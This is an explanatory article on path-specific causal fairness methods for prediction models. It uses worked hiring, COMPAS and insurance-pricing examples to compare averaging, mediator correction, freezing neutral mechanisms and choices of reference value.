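These are, in order, the baseline distribution, the attribute model, the mediator model and the outcome model. Suppose the company forbids every effect of sex on the rating, keeps both equations linear, and starts from normal noise with variance 1. The table shows the closest fair world for three choices of which parts may change.

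| What may change | Men's advantage in qualifications | Men's direct advantage in ratings | Divergence | Score for a new applicant |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| Nothing | 2 | 1 | 0 | A + C + M |
| Outcome model | 2 | −2 | 0.59 | 1.5 − 2A + C + M |
| Mediator model | −1 | 1 | 0.59 | 1.5 + 2C |
| Both | 0.5 | −0.68 | 0.38 | 1.5 + 2C |

If only the mediator model may change, managers in the "fair" world still favor men by 1 point, and the total effect is zero only because men are 1 point less qualified than women. If only the outcome model may change, managers penalize men by 2 points to offset their better qualifications. The two worlds diverge equally from the observed data, so the divergence is no reason to prefer either.

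Changing the baseline distribution or the attribute model would not reduce the average effect of sex here, because the effect is the same at every age. If it varied with age, the company could reduce the average by changing the model's age distribution, without treating anyone differently.

### New applicants come from the observed world

The next applicants will come from the real world, not the hypothetical fair one. If the company has changed only the mediator model, its outcome model is still A + C + M. When the company enters P's actual qualifications, he therefore scores 6, as he did before it imposed the constraint.

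Nabi and Shpitser therefore divide the inputs into retained and averaged variables. A retained variable has the same distribution in both worlds, so the company can use the applicant's own value. For an averaged variable, the company averages over the values the applicant might have had in the fair world. In the example, the company replaces P's 5 points of qualifications with 0.5, the fair-world average for men with C = 0, which gives him a score of 1.5.

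They concede that the choice of which variables to retain "is not obvious". Retaining more variables preserves more information about each applicant but lets less of the distribution change, so the fair world can end up further from the observed one. They retain the variables whose models do not appear in the estimator of the forbidden effect, and leave a more principled rule to future work. They regard some loss of information as unavoidable, because using all of it led to discrimination in the first place.

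The company may also have to average over variables whose own models haven't changed. Chiappa and Gillam (2018), in *Path-Specific Counterfactual Fairness*, show this with the two-mediator model that Tang and colleagues later used. Suppose the company removes the forbidden effect by setting θ(A→Y) and θ(A→M) to zero. The equation for L stays the same, but a real applicant's L still reflects the effect of sex on M, so the company has to average over L too.

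### A closer distribution can predict worse

In *Optimal Training of Fair Predictive Models*, Nabi and colleagues prove that allowing more factors to change never increases the divergence (Theorem 1). This is because any fair distribution that an analyst can reach by changing only the outcome model is still available when the mediator model may change as well, and the minimum over a larger set cannot be higher. In the hiring example, the divergence falls from 0.59 to 0.38.

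The theorem compares two sets of factors only when one contains the other, and it concerns the distribution rather than the predictions. Nabi and colleagues expected a closer fair world to predict better as long as the statistical model was correct, but their first simulation shows that this can fail when the analyst has to average over some of the inputs.

They generated 5,000 records in which the protected attribute had a direct effect of 2.19 and 20% of the outcomes were missing. They fitted the model four times, each with a different estimator of that effect, and limited the estimate to between −0.05 and 0.05. All four estimators are consistent, meaning that with correct models they converge on the true effect as the sample grows. But they rely on different factors, so the rule for retained variables leaves different inputs available for prediction in each case. The figures are averages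 over 100 repetitions.

| Estimator | Models that may change | Inputs used for a new person | Divergence | Mean squared error |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| No constraint | none | A, M, C | 0 | 1.002 |
| Mediation formula | mediator, outcome | A, C | 0.395 | 3.459 |
| Inverse weighting | attribute, mediator | C | 0.101 | 5.009 |
| Mixed | attribute, outcome | M, C | 0.240 | 2.795 |
| Augmented weighting | attribute, mediator, outcome | C | 0.082 | 4.867 |

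Augmented weighting lets all three models change and gives the closest distribution, but its predictions are among the worst because they use only the baseline variable. The mixed estimator's distribution is about three times as far away, but its error is the smallest of the four because it keeps the mediator M. According to a calculation from the published simulation equations, averaging over M would raise the error from 1.0 to about 3.0 even without a fairness constraint. Most of the accuracy lost with the mediation formula therefore comes from ignoring M rather than from removing the direct effect.

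An analyst could choose among these estimators for purely statistical reasons, such as robustness to a wrong model, without realising that the choice also determines whether an applicant's qualifications count.

The divergences also need caution, because 0.101 does not measure the distance to a distribution with no direct effect. Inverse weighting leaves the outcome model unchanged, and in this simulation no change to the mediator model alone could bring the direct effect below about 1.9. The estimate fell to 0.05 because the altered attribute and mediator models produced the wrong weights for the recorded outcomes. The resulting scores still have no direct effect, because they depend only on C.

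### Changing the weight of each applicant

In these four fits, the baseline distribution stayed as observed, with each of the n people in the data having weight 1/n. Nabi and colleagues also propose a "hybrid likelihood" that lets the weights change. Let dᵢ be the direct effect among people with the same baseline characteristics as person i. The new weights are

weight of person i = (1/n) · 1 / (1 + λdᵢ)

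where λ takes the value that makes the weighted average effect zero. If the average effect was positive to begin with, people with a positive dᵢ now count for less and people with a negative dᵢ for more.

In a second simulation with the same data, the hybrid likelihood reduced the mean squared error from 3.497 to 1.166, close to the 0.999 of the unconstrained model. With two mediators, it reduced the error from 2.484 to 1.131. Some of this improvement is unrelated to the weights, because the hybrid method also uses each person's own mediator values, whereas the method it replaced averages over them.

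A more serious problem is that changing the weights does not change who applies. In the simulation, the direct effect is about 2.4 for people with C = 0 and −1.8 for people with C = 2. Giving more weight to people with high C can therefore bring the average effect to zero, but real applicants will still arrive in the original proportions. Nabi and Shpitser raised the same objection to repairing only the training data.

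One can check how much this matters by applying the closed-form solution for the closest prediction function to the published equations. The solution implies that a score with no direct effect among actual applicants has a mean squared error of at least about 1.9. The hybrid method's error of 1.166 is below that minimum, which suggests that more than half of the original effect of 2.19 remains in real applicants' scores. A company that wants its scores to be fair to actual applicants should keep the baseline distribution fixed.

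Nabi and Benkeser's method changes only the prediction function, and it lets a company use all of a new applicant's data without averaging.

### Averaging over a mediator or correcting it

Chiappa and Gillam propose another way to keep information about the applicant. They correct the mediators instead of averaging over them, which takes three steps:

1. Infer the noise terms from the applicant's data. For P, U = 5 − 2 − 0 = 3.
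2. Recompute the mediator without the forbidden link. P's corrected qualifications are C + U = 3.
3. Predict from the corrected values, again without the forbidden links.

With a constant that keeps the average rating at 1.5, P's corrected score is 1.5 + 0 + 3 = 4.5, while averaging gives him 1.5. Q scores 3.5 under both methods because her qualifications are exactly average for a woman of her age. So P gets the job if the company corrects, and Q gets it if the company averages. P could fairly complain about averaging, because it ignores 3 points of qualifications that are not due to his sex.

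Correction depends heavily on the right equations. If the model omits an interaction between sex and age, that interaction ends up in the inferred noise, which then differs systematically between women and men. The "corrected" qualifications therefore still carry an effect of sex. Chiappa and Gillam address this by adding a hidden variable for each mediator that needs correcting. A neural network infers the variable from the applicant's data, and a penalty during training pushes its distribution toward being the same for women and men.

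Chiappa and Gillam tested the method on the Adult income data, with the same attributes as Nabi and Shpitser and nearly the same graph. After 5,000 training steps without the penalty, the corrected predictions were 81.7% accurate, but the hidden variable for marital status still differed considerably between the sexes. By 15,000 steps, most of that difference had gone and accuracy was 79.4%. By 20,000 steps, accuracy had dropped to 74.0%, which Chiappa and Gillam describe as the level of a dummy classifier. Nabi and Shpitser's averaging had reached 72%, so it did no better on these data than ignoring the inputs. However, finding that the hidden variable is distributed similarly for both sexes is only indirect evidence that the forbidden effect is gone.

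A company also has to decide whether to correct the past outcomes it trains on. *Fair Data Adaptation with Quantile Preservation* (Plečko and Meinshausen, 2019) gives an example in which the protected attribute affects two variables, X and R. Only X affects the outcome, and the company objects only to the attribute's effect on X. If the company corrects X but not the past outcomes, those outcomes still reflect that effect. A regression trained on them will then give weight to R because R helps to reveal the attribute. The paper's method avoids this by transforming the outcomes as well.

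### What a correction assumes about a person

To correct P's qualifications, the company has to assume what they would have been if he were a woman. Plečko and Meinshausen assume that a person's rank stays the same. In their loan example, a woman with more education than 60% of women is given the level that exceeds 60% of men. They then adjust her salary in the same way, matching its rank among women with her actual level of education to the same rank among men with her corrected level.

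They accept that nobody can test this assumption, even in principle. They defend it by arguing that matching ranks moves people as little as possible between the two distributions, and that taking away a very successful person's high rank would be hard to justify. If the assumption is wrong, their method still guarantees that predictions have the same distribution for women and men when no path is allowed, but it no longer guarantees that a particular woman gets the score she would have had as a man.

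The same data and causal graph are compatible with very different assumptions about what would have happened to an individual under another treatment. De Lara (2025), in *Canonical Representations of Markovian Structural Causal Models*, imagines a randomised trial in which Alice received a dose of 4 and had a health outcome of 5. Two assumptions that give the same results in every trial imply different outcomes for her at a dose of 6. Her outcome would have been about 6.9 if patients' outcomes rank in the same order at both doses, but about 12.6 if the order reverses, so that whoever does worst at one dose does best at the other.

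This is also true of the hiring example. Let ρ again be the correlation between a person's noise terms as a man and as a woman. If P's qualifications are u points above the average for men of his age, his expected corrected score is

1.5 + 2C + ρu

With u = 3, he scores 4.5 if ρ = 1, 1.5 if ρ = 0, and −1.5 if ρ = −1. Subtracting the effect of sex assumes ρ = 1. Averaging gives the score for ρ = 0, where knowing that he is better qualified than other men doesn't help predict how he would compare with other women if he were a woman. Nabi and Shpitser don't claim that ρ = 0.

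The company already assumes ρ = 1 when it writes M = 2A + C + U, because each person then has the same U as a man and as a woman. De Lara points out that a model with additive noise always preserves ranks. A company may choose this form for convenience without noticing that it has also made an assumption about individuals.

For qualifications, ρ is probably well above zero, because talent and effort would presumably carry over to some extent. This favors correction over averaging in hiring, but does not justify setting ρ to exactly 1.

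Yes-or-no variables create a further difficulty. Suppose 80% of men and 20% of women have a degree, and the company wants to adjust the women's records to match the men's. Under Plečko and Meinshausen's procedure, women with a degree keep it, and each woman without one receives a degree with probability 0.75. Two women with identical records can then get different scores by chance. Averaging over the two possible results would give both women the same score, which seems fairer here.

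### Recent methods

*Overcoming Fairness Trade-offs via Pre-processing* (2025) preserves the ranking within each group and corrects test data as well as training data, so new applicants get the same treatment as past ones.

*Counterfactually Fair Regression via Optimal Transport* (Generali Lince, Gaucher and colleagues, 2026) relies on weaker assumptions about individuals. The researchers separate a student's underlying ability, which stays fixed when the protected attribute changes, from luck, which they draw again. Among students of equal ability, predicted grades must have the same distribution in each group. The most accurate way to achieve this is to find a student's rank among students of the same group and ability, and average the predictions at that rank across groups. In the hiring example, this again gives 1.5 − 2A + C + M, so the company can use that formula without assuming that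 a person's luck would have been the same.

They tested the method on data from more than 21,000 American law students, with race as the protected attribute. Predicting grades from inferred ability alone increased the typical error by 8.6% compared with the unconstrained model, while their method increased it by 5.4%. Both removed at least 99% of the measured unfairness. When they inferred ability with a neural network instead of a causal model, both methods added less than 0.5% to the error, but 40% of the unfairness remained when predicting from ability alone and 20% remained with their method. How an analyst infers ability can therefore matter more than the choice between these two methods.

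*Learning Counterfactually Fair Models via Improved Generation with Neural Causal Models* (Kher et al., 2025) trains a network to estimate the whole distribution of a person's unobserved traits. Where the data do not determine the counterfactual, the paper adds a penalty that keeps the counterfactual close to the person's actual record. This applies minimal deviation to individuals, and for a single numerical variable it favors preserving ranks.

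In *FairPFN*, Robertson, Hollmann and colleagues (2025) do without a causal graph by training a model on about 1.5 million synthetic causal processes. They generated biased data from each process, then removed every arrow leaving the protected attribute and recomputed the outcomes with the same noise. The trained model predicts these fair outcomes for a new dataset by, in effect, averaging over the causal processes that could explain it. A company using the model doesn't have to decide which factors may change, because the design of the synthetic data already fixes this. The design also treats every effect of the protected attribute as unfair, so the model does not suit a company that wants to allow some paths.

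## Keeping the neutral parts of the process unchanged

Minimal deviation keeps applicants' scores close to the original ones, but it lets any input's weight change if that improves the fit. Another rule preserves the weights of the inputs that nobody has objected to. The company first fits its equations without a fairness constraint, then disables only the links it considers unfair and leaves the others as estimated. In the hiring example, both rules can lead to 1.5 − 2A + C + M if sex and age are independent. If they are associated, minimal deviation gives age more weight than the managers did.

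### Fitting first and disabling afterwards

Tang and colleagues proposed this approach in response to their linear demonstration, in which refitting changed the weight of an arrow nobody had objected to. They judge single arrows in the causal graph as well as whole paths. An arrow that people consider unfair is an objectionable component, and every other arrow is a neutral component. Objectionable arrows need not start at the protected attribute. Their paper mentions discrimination based on height, weight, accent and marital status, so a company could object to an arrow from accent to interview grade even if its policy protects only sex.

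The procedure has three steps:

1. Fit an equation for each variable from its direct causes, with no fairness constraint.
2. Feed a fixed value into each objectionable link in place of the applicant's own value.
3. Work through the graph from causes to effects, recomputing whatever lies downstream of a fixed value and using the applicant's recorded data for the rest.

In a linear model, the company could instead delete the objectionable terms. Tang and colleagues agreed that this leaves the neutral links unchanged, but it works only if the objectionable terms are separate from the others, and a neural network has no distinct group of parameters for the influence of sex. Fixing the inputs works with any fitted function because it doesn't change the parameters.

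### When age is associated with sex

Suppose now that sex and age share a common cause, though neither affects the other, and that older applicants are more often men. C has variance 1, and the probability that an applicant is a man is 0.5 + 0.2C. The equations for qualifications and ratings are the same as before, with noise variances of 1, and the company still forbids every effect of sex. The rating can be written as

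Y = 3A + C + (M − 2A) + V

The constraint removes the term 3A. But age now helps to predict sex, so least squares recovers some of the lost accuracy by giving age more weight:

new weight of age = 1 + 3 × 0.2 = 1.6

This is omitted-variable bias. When a regression leaves out a variable that affects the outcome, the weights on the inputs associated with that variable absorb part of its effect. With one such input, the change in its weight is the omitted variable's effect multiplied by the slope from regressing the omitted variable on that input.

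The table compares the resulting formula with the one that keeps the weight of age at 1. Q is still the woman with C = 1 and M = 1, and R is a woman with C = 0 and M = 2.4.

| Formula | Mean squared error | Men's average lead | Q's score | R's score |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| A + C + M (unconstrained) | 1.00 | 4.60 | 2.0 | 2.4 |
| 1.5 − 2A + 1.6C + M | 2.89 | 2.08 | 4.1 | 3.9 |
| 1.5 − 2A + C + M | 3.25 | 1.60 | 3.5 | 3.9 |

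Minimal deviation, measured by squared error among linear models, selects the formula with 1.6C. Both constrained formulas are admissible, since changing a person's sex doesn't change their age. But the extra weight on age puts Q ahead of R, reversing the original order of the two women, because Q's age makes her more like the male applicants. It also restores 0.48 points of men's average lead.

Keeping the weight of age at 1 raises the mean squared error by 0.36. That error is measured against the managers' ratings, which include the points that men gain from their sex. The formula with 1.6C predicts these ratings better only because it uses age as a clue to whether the applicant is a man. It contains no more information about how good an older applicant is compared with a younger one of the same sex.

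Omitted-variable bias also explains why the weight of qualifications rose from 1 to 1.25 when the company deleted sex from the original equation for ratings. That increase raised the effect along the allowed path from 2 points to 2.5, so half of the forbidden 1-point effect came back through qualifications.

Lenders and insurers face the same problem when the law bars them from using race but lets them use postcodes. *Marrying Fairness and Explainability in Supervised Learning* (Grabowicz, Perello and Mishra, 2022) gives an example in which loan clerks set interest rates by salary and race and ignore the applicant's neighborhood, which is correlated with race but not with salary. If a bank trains a model on these decisions but leaves out race, the model charges people from poorer neighborhoods more, in proportion to the correlation. The paper calls this induced discrimination. It reproduces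 redlining, the practice of denying loans to racial groups by denying them to the areas where they live.

The objection from Grabowicz and colleagues also applies to path-specific constraints. A company can declare a path fair because the business needs the variable on it, but if nothing limits how much influence may pass along that path, a model can use it as a substitute for the forbidden path. Almost any input that improves predictions could count as a business need. They therefore want to remove the protected attribute's influence from a model while keeping the influence of everything else.

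Their basic method fits the full model, including race, and then averages its predictions for each applicant over the races in the population. In the loan example, this leaves the weight of salary unchanged and the weight of neighborhood at zero. If an earlier variable, such as salary, itself reflects discrimination, they correct it first. In the hiring example, correcting each applicant's qualifications and then averaging over sex gives exactly 1.5 − 2A + C + M, whether or not age is associated with sex.

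The economists Pope and Sydnor (2011) had already proposed, in *Implementing Anti-discrimination Policies in Statistical Profiling Models*, a way to remove the proxy effects of characteristics such as race while predicting better than a model that bars contentious inputs outright. They illustrated it with data from a US system that profiles unemployed workers. In the hiring example, barring age and refitting the model would raise the mean squared error to 4.17, compared with 3.25 when the weight of age stays at 1. The weight of adjusted qualifications would also rise to 1.8, because they would stand in for both age and sex.

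### Does a changed link stop being neutral?

Tang and colleagues' main argument for leaving neutral links alone is that a judgment about a link may no longer hold if the link changes. People who accept that age affects ratings have accepted the effect at its current size. They might not accept it if a fitting procedure made it larger or smaller.

That is true, but it doesn't show that every change is unfair. Someone who says that age may count has probably not approved a weight of exactly 1, and might have no objection to 1.1. The company might also have a good reason to change the weight, such as the job now requiring more experience. In the correlated example, the extra 0.6 equals the forbidden effect multiplied by the association between sex and age. This supports a narrower argument, that the change is objectionable because of where it came from, even if it is small.

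Most causal fairness constraints concern what the prediction would be if a variable, such as sex, had a different value. Tang and colleagues think procedural fairness requires asking what the prediction would be if a mechanism had worked differently. The formula with 1.6C works well when only the variable changes, because an applicant whose sex changed would keep the same score. But it is wrong for a change in mechanism. If sex affected neither qualifications nor ratings, a year of age would be worth no more to an applicant than it is now, and nobody would need age as a clue to sex.

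For those who prefer constrained fitting, Tang and colleagues suggest a compromise in which the company limits the effects along forbidden paths and also keeps the effects along neutral paths near their unconstrained values. This could require listing many paths and checking that the data identify each effect. It also reintroduces a tolerance. If the company allows the direct weight of age to differ from 1 by at most 0.1, least squares gives 1.1. The added squared error falls from 0.36 to 0.25, but the score still uses age as a proxy for sex as much as the tolerance allows.

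### Matching real effects along allowed paths

Plečko and Bareinboim (2023) give a formal requirement for allowed paths in *Reconciling Predictive and Statistical Parity*. They point out that earlier path-specific constraints set forbidden effects to zero but did not specify how large the allowed effects should be. They require an allowed path to have the same effect on the prediction as on the real outcome.

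They arrive at this by comparing two criteria. Statistical parity requires predictions to be independent of the protected attribute. Predictive parity requires actual outcomes to be independent of the attribute among people with the same prediction. Both can hold only in degenerate cases where the outcome is independent of the attribute.

The hiring example shows what predictive parity requires, if we leave age out of it. Take a man and a woman with the same unconstrained prediction. Being a man has added 3 points to his, so the part of his qualifications that sex doesn't affect must be 3 points lower than hers. The two differences cancel, and their expected ratings are equal. This works because the prediction reflects the whole effect of sex on the rating. Plečko and Bareinboim prove a general version of this decomposition for a graph without baseline variables, and then apply the idea to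 each kind of effect separately. They call the resulting requirement causal predictive parity:

effect on the prediction = 0, if the path is forbidden

effect on the prediction = effect on the real outcome, if the path is allowed

Forbidding every path leads toward statistical parity, while allowing every path leads toward predictive parity. The company can also allow or forbid associations due to common causes, which count as a separate route.

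This requirement can determine weights that the earlier constraints left open. Suppose the company forbids only the direct effect of sex, so α = 0. The allowed effect through qualifications is 2 points in the real ratings and 2m in the score, so m must be 1. Men are on average 0.8 higher on the age scale, and each unit of age adds 2 points to the rating, 1 directly and 1 through qualifications, so the association between sex and age contributes 1.6 points. It contributes 0.8(c + m) to the score, which must also equal 1.6, and since m = 1, c must be 1. The resulting score is 0.5 + C + M, the original formula without the direct effect of sex.

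If the company also forbids the effect through qualifications, α and m must both be zero. Matching the association then gives c = 2 and the formula 1.5 + 2C, whereas refitting the ratings on age alone would give a weight of 2.6. But if sex and age are independent, the association is zero for every value of c, so age can again have any weight. Causal predictive parity restricts only how sex is related to the score, so it preserves the weight of a neutral input only if that input is associated with sex.

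Plečko and Bareinboim tested the COMPAS risk tool against actual reoffending, treating associations through age and sex as allowed and direct and indirect effects of race as forbidden. Being non-white rather than white directly raised the chance of a high-risk prediction by 6 percentage points, though it had almost no direct effect on reoffending. The indirect effect was 7.7 points for the predictions and 5.1 for reoffending. The tool therefore failed on both forbidden effects. It passed on the allowed association, which was 3.8 points for the predictions and 3.2 for reoffending.

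Their own corrected predictions had no statistically significant direct or indirect effect, and the allowed association was 2.8 points, with a margin of error of 1.2. They count this as matching 3.2 because a test found no significant difference. This standard is lenient because the data are compatible with anything from 1.5 to 4.0 points, and a smaller dataset would make it even easier to meet.

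### A version with slopes

Matching average effects still leaves some freedom in choosing a model, because very different functions can have the same average effect. Edström and colleagues instead compare slopes, meaning partial derivatives of the expected value, at every point. Forbidden paths must still have no effect for anyone. Each step along an allowed path must have the same slope in the prediction procedure as in the real process. Allowed paths may start at any variable, not just the protected attribute, so the requirement also covers neutral inputs that are independent of sex.

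In the hiring example with only the direct path forbidden, the score must therefore rise by exactly 1 for each unit of age and 1 for each unit of qualifications, for everyone. Only functions of the form a + C + M do this, so the constant a is the only thing left to choose.

A predictor this well determined may not exist, however. Edström and colleagues prove that, if the direct link from X to Y is forbidden and the link from W to Y is allowed, a predictor can satisfy both requirements if and only if

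∂²E[Y | direct causes] / ∂w∂x = 0

X and W must not interact. If the prediction ignores X, its slope in W can't depend on X. That slope must equal the real slope, so the real slope can't depend on X either.

Suppose the managers give women half a point for each unit of age and men a point and a half:

Y = A + 0.5C + A·C + M + V

The company considers the effect of age neutral and wants to preserve it, but the effect differs by sex, with a slope of 0.5 for women and 1.5 for men. The company could use either slope, and the averaging method of Grabowicz and colleagues would give 1. With M at its actual value, Q ranks ahead of R if the slope is 1.5 and behind her if it is 0.5 or 1. The slope depends on the value of sex that the company feeds into the disabled link.

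The interaction itself seems objectionable, because managers should not reward age more in men, but the company cannot infer from this what the slope would have been otherwise. The managers may have overvalued older men's experience or undervalued older women's, and the data fit both explanations.

This obstacle does not arise for average effects. Plečko and Bareinboim show that, for any choice of allowed paths, least squares under the corresponding constraints gives a predictor that satisfies their requirement. Their version is easier to satisfy because it fixes only a few averages, whereas the version with slopes fixes the function's behavior at every point.

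Edström and colleagues show that when a forbidden path runs through a mediator, correcting the mediator may be enough, even if the outcome equation contains an interaction. In their example, X affects W, and the effect of W on the outcome depends on a neutral variable Z, but the equation for W has no interaction. They predict W from Z alone and then use this prediction, with the original interaction, to predict the outcome. The prediction of W omits whatever is particular to the person, and the method needs a neutral cause of W to predict from.

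### A tuned compromise and its results

When no predictor satisfies both requirements, Edström and colleagues look for a compromise. They train a neural network without constraints, start a second network from the same parameters, and then adjust it to minimise

difference from the original predictions + λ₁ × slopes along forbidden paths + λ₂ × changes in slopes along allowed paths

The user sets λ₁ and λ₂. A high λ₁ gives priority to removing forbidden effects, and a high λ₂ to preserving allowed ones.

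In a linear simulation, the outcome had a slope of −1 in the protected attribute X and of 1 in each of two allowed variables, Z and W. X shared a common cause with Z and was a cause of W. When Edström and colleagues penalised only the forbidden slope, the one in X, it went to zero, but the slopes in Z and W fell from about 1 to about 0.5. The formula for omitted-variable bias gives slopes of 0.8 and 0.4 for the best linear fit, so both were expected to fall, although the network divided the change more evenly. Adding the penalty for allowed slopes largely prevented the fall. Increasing both penalties together improved both kinds of fairness but reduced accuracy somewhat.

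They then made the outcome the product of X, Z and W, so that the existence condition failed. Stronger penalties now reduced the forbidden slope but did not bring the allowed slopes any closer to the true ones. A network fitted without constraints also predicted poorly when X was then fixed at its mean. That mean is zero in this simulation, so the true function predicts zero for everyone there.

The COMPAS experiment ruled out the direct effects of race, sex and age on reoffending but allowed effects through prior offences and the degree of the charge. The table gives averages over 1,000 resampled datasets. AUC measures how well a model ranks people by risk, where 0.5 is no better than guessing and 1 is a perfect ranking.

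| Method | Accuracy | AUC | Remaining forbidden slopes | Change in allowed slopes |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| No constraint | 0.69 | 0.75 | 0.60 | 0.00 |
| λ₁ = 10, λ₂ = 10 | 0.66 | 0.69 | 0.06 | 0.05 |
| λ₁ = 10, λ₂ = 1 | 0.65 | 0.69 | 0.00 | 0.22 |
| λ₁ = 10, λ₂ = 0 | 0.64 | 0.69 | 0.00 | 0.38 |
| Forbidden inputs fixed at typical values | 0.63 | 0.68 | 0.00 | 0.34 |

With equal penalties, the network removed nine tenths of the forbidden slopes and left the allowed ones almost unchanged. It was at least as accurate as the other constrained models.

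The last row is the most relevant to the rule of freezing the neutral mechanisms, because its method keeps the fitted function and replaces only the forbidden inputs. Yet the allowed slopes changed by 0.34, which is not clearly better than the 0.38 from tuning that ignored them. The likely reason is that the inputs interact, so the slope in prior offences for a person of typical age, sex and race differs from the slope for the person being scored. Leaving a mechanism unchanged therefore leaves its effect on each person unchanged only when the forbidden inputs do not interact with the rest.

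Equal penalties worked less well than the slopes indicated. Race, sex and the degree of the charge each have two values in these data, so a slope is only a proxy for the difference in the score between those values. When Edström and colleagues measured that difference, the average remaining effect of sex on the network's raw score was 0.11, rather than the 0.01 estimated from the slope. The change in the effect of the charge was 0.11 rather than 0.02, compared with 0.25 for the network without the second penalty. They recommend penalising the differences themselves if those are what the user cares about.

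### Links that carry both kinds of influence

Even without interactions, the company has to decide where to cut a forbidden path. It can cut the path from sex through qualifications to the rating at either arrow. The arrow from qualifications to the rating also carries the influence of age and of everything else that makes an applicant qualified, so cutting it removes those influences too.

The choice matters even if the company never refits an equation. In the hiring example, with the direct link also disabled, cutting A→M gives 1.5 − 2A + C + M if the company keeps the rest of each applicant's qualifications, and 1.5 + 2C if it predicts qualifications from age. Cutting M→Y gives 1.5 + C.

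The company was already trying to choose among these same three formulas. Freezing the neutral mechanisms rules out the weight of 1.6 for age, but it does not determine the choice between P and Q.

It does at least give the company the more concrete question of which link in the path is unfair. If men have better qualifications because they had better access to training, the unfair link is from sex to qualifications. If managers reward a qualification that has nothing to do with the job, the unfair link is from qualifications to the rating. A constraint on the whole path does not distinguish between these cases.

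Someone who thinks the unfairness lies in access to training still has to choose between 1.5 − 2A + C + M and 1.5 + 2C. In a worked example, Tang and colleagues recompute the variable behind a disabled link from its fitted equation, without adding back anything particular to the person. This corresponds to 1.5 + 2C, so P could object to it just as he could object to averaging.

### What the rule takes for granted

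The rule makes the label "neutral" more important. Under minimal deviation, a link that nobody has examined may move in either direction. If the company freezes everything it hasn't objected to, it preserves such a link, along with any unfairness in it. For example, one manager may see the weight of age as a reward for experience, and another may see it as discrimination against younger applicants. If the company freezes that weight, it sides with the first manager. It could avoid some of these problems by requiring a positive reason before it calls a link neutral, but it would then need to examine many more links.

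An estimated weight may also differ from the true effect. Suppose managers favor applicants from wealthy families by 1 point, the company has no data on wealth, and wealth rises by 0.3 for each unit of age. Then even the unconstrained regression gives age a weight of 1.3, and the company would preserve 0.3 points of class bias while believing it was protecting a neutral link. So omitted-variable bias is a reason to keep the unconstrained weights only if the unconstrained model has no serious omissions of its own.

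An arrow that points the wrong way in the causal graph can be just as damaging. Grabowicz and colleagues note that if an input is a consequence of the outcome, a regression can show an effect of the protected attribute where none exists. For example, a company might predict ratings using a bonus that it awarded partly because of the rating. If sex also affects bonuses, people with the same bonus but different sexes will tend to have different ratings, even if managers ignore sex when rating them. Disabling the apparent link from sex to the rating would then correct for a bias the managers didn't have.

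Grabowicz and colleagues argue that their method is still worth using when nobody can verify the causal model. Whatever the real process is, the inputs of a fitted model cause its predictions, and a developer can prevent one input from taking over the influence of another. They add that the law may judge developers by their intentions and the care they took. This is a reasonable defense of the developer, but a rejected applicant may care more whether the model gives age the right weight than whether that weight has stayed the same.

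Finally, the rule assumes that changing one mechanism does not change the others. Tang and colleagues call this modularity and warn that it may fail when there is feedback or when a system changes over time. Hiring is plausibly such a system. If managers stopped favoring men, more women might expect to benefit from training and pursue it, which would change the equation for qualifications. The frozen equations describe how applicants behaved under the old ratings, so a company that uses them for long should expect to re-estimate them.

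## Choosing the value that replaces a blocked input

A company that disables the link from sex to the rating still has to enter a number for sex, because the fitted formula needs one. It enters the same reference value for every applicant. Any reference value blocks the link, since an applicant's own sex no longer affects the rating through it. In an additive formula, the choice of value doesn't affect who ranks first, but if sex interacts with another input, the choice can change who gets the job.

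### What the reference value changes

Suppose the company in the hiring example forbids only the direct link and enters the same value r for everyone's sex. The score is then r + C + M. Changing r from 0 to 1 adds a point to everyone's score, so the ranking doesn't change. But the choice of r still matters if the company hires everyone above a fixed threshold. Q, the woman with C = 1 and M = 1, scores 2 if r = 0 and 3 if r = 1, so with a threshold of 2.5 she is hired only if r = 1. The company could also choose an intermediate value, such as r = 0.5, which keeps the average score equal to the average rating of 1.5.

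Now suppose the managers give men more credit for the same qualifications, so that the fitted score is

A + (1 + A)M + 1.5C

Each point of qualifications adds 1 to a woman's score and 2 to a man's. In this example, P is a man with M = 1 and C = 0, and Q is a woman with M = 0 and C = 1. The company again disables only the direct link from sex to the rating.

| Value entered for sex | P's score | Q's score | Who gets a single job |
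|---|---|---|---|
| 0 (everyone treated as a woman) | 1 | 1.5 | Q |
| 1 (everyone treated as a man) | 3 | 2.5 | P |
| Even average of the two scores | 2 | 2 | tie |

The reference value now determines how much qualifications count for all applicants, while the weight on age stays at 1.5. A high reference value helps P because he has the qualifications, and it would help a woman with the same record just as much.

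To prove their condition for preserving neutral slopes, Edström and colleagues construct the fair predictor by entering an arbitrary constant for the forbidden input. The condition is that this input interacts with none of the others, and when it holds, changing the constant shifts all scores by the same amount. So a company that can preserve every neutral slope exactly can choose any reference value without changing its ranking.

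Their COMPAS experiment suggests how much a fixed cutoff can matter. The method that set the forbidden inputs to typical values scored every defendant as an African-American man of average age. It ranked defendants about as well as the other constrained models did. But with predicted probabilities above 0.5 counted as predictions of reoffending, its F1 score was 0.51, while the others scored between 0.58 and 0.60. F1 combines the proportion of flagged people who reoffend with the proportion of reoffenders whom the model flags. The reference values plausibly lowered F1 by shifting the scores relative to the cutoff. If so, a different cutoff would recover much of the loss.

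### Averaging over the protected attribute

Insurers face a version of this problem when the law forbids them to price by gender. *Discrimination-free insurance pricing* (Lindholm, Richman and colleagues, 2022) proposes fitting the best available model with gender included, then averaging its predictions over gender with the same weights for every customer. This is essentially Pope and Sydnor's procedure, and it keeps variables such as smoking from standing in for gender. Smoking can still affect the price through its own effect on claims, so in path-specific terms the method blocks only the direct path from gender to price.

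Their definition allows "potentially arbitrary" weights. They illustrate it with an invented portfolio in which women file more claims than men and most smokers are women. The table extends their calculation to other weights.

| Method | Claims per smoker | Claims per non-smoker | Predicted total |
|---|---|---|---|
| Leave gender out of the model | 0.229 | 0.176 | 112.0 |
| Weight on women 0% | 0.167 | 0.159 | 95.1 |
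| Weight on women 44.8% | 0.200 | 0.184 | 110.8 |
| Weight on women 48.3% | 0.202 | 0.186 | 112.0 |
| Weight on women 100% | 0.241 | 0.214 | 130.1 |

Averaging removes the omitted-variable bias in the first row at any weight, but the weight still affects the extra charge for smoking. That charge is nearly four times as large when the insurer treats everyone as a woman as when it treats everyone as a man.

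Women make up 44.8% of the portfolio. A follow-up paper, *A multi-task network approach for calculating discrimination-free insurance prices* (Lindholm, Richman and colleagues, 2022), calls the actual proportions the "most natural" choice of weights. These weights also have a causal justification if gender affects smoking, both affect claims, and there are no hidden common causes. The weighted average is then the expected number of claims after an intervention that makes a person a smoker or a non-smoker.

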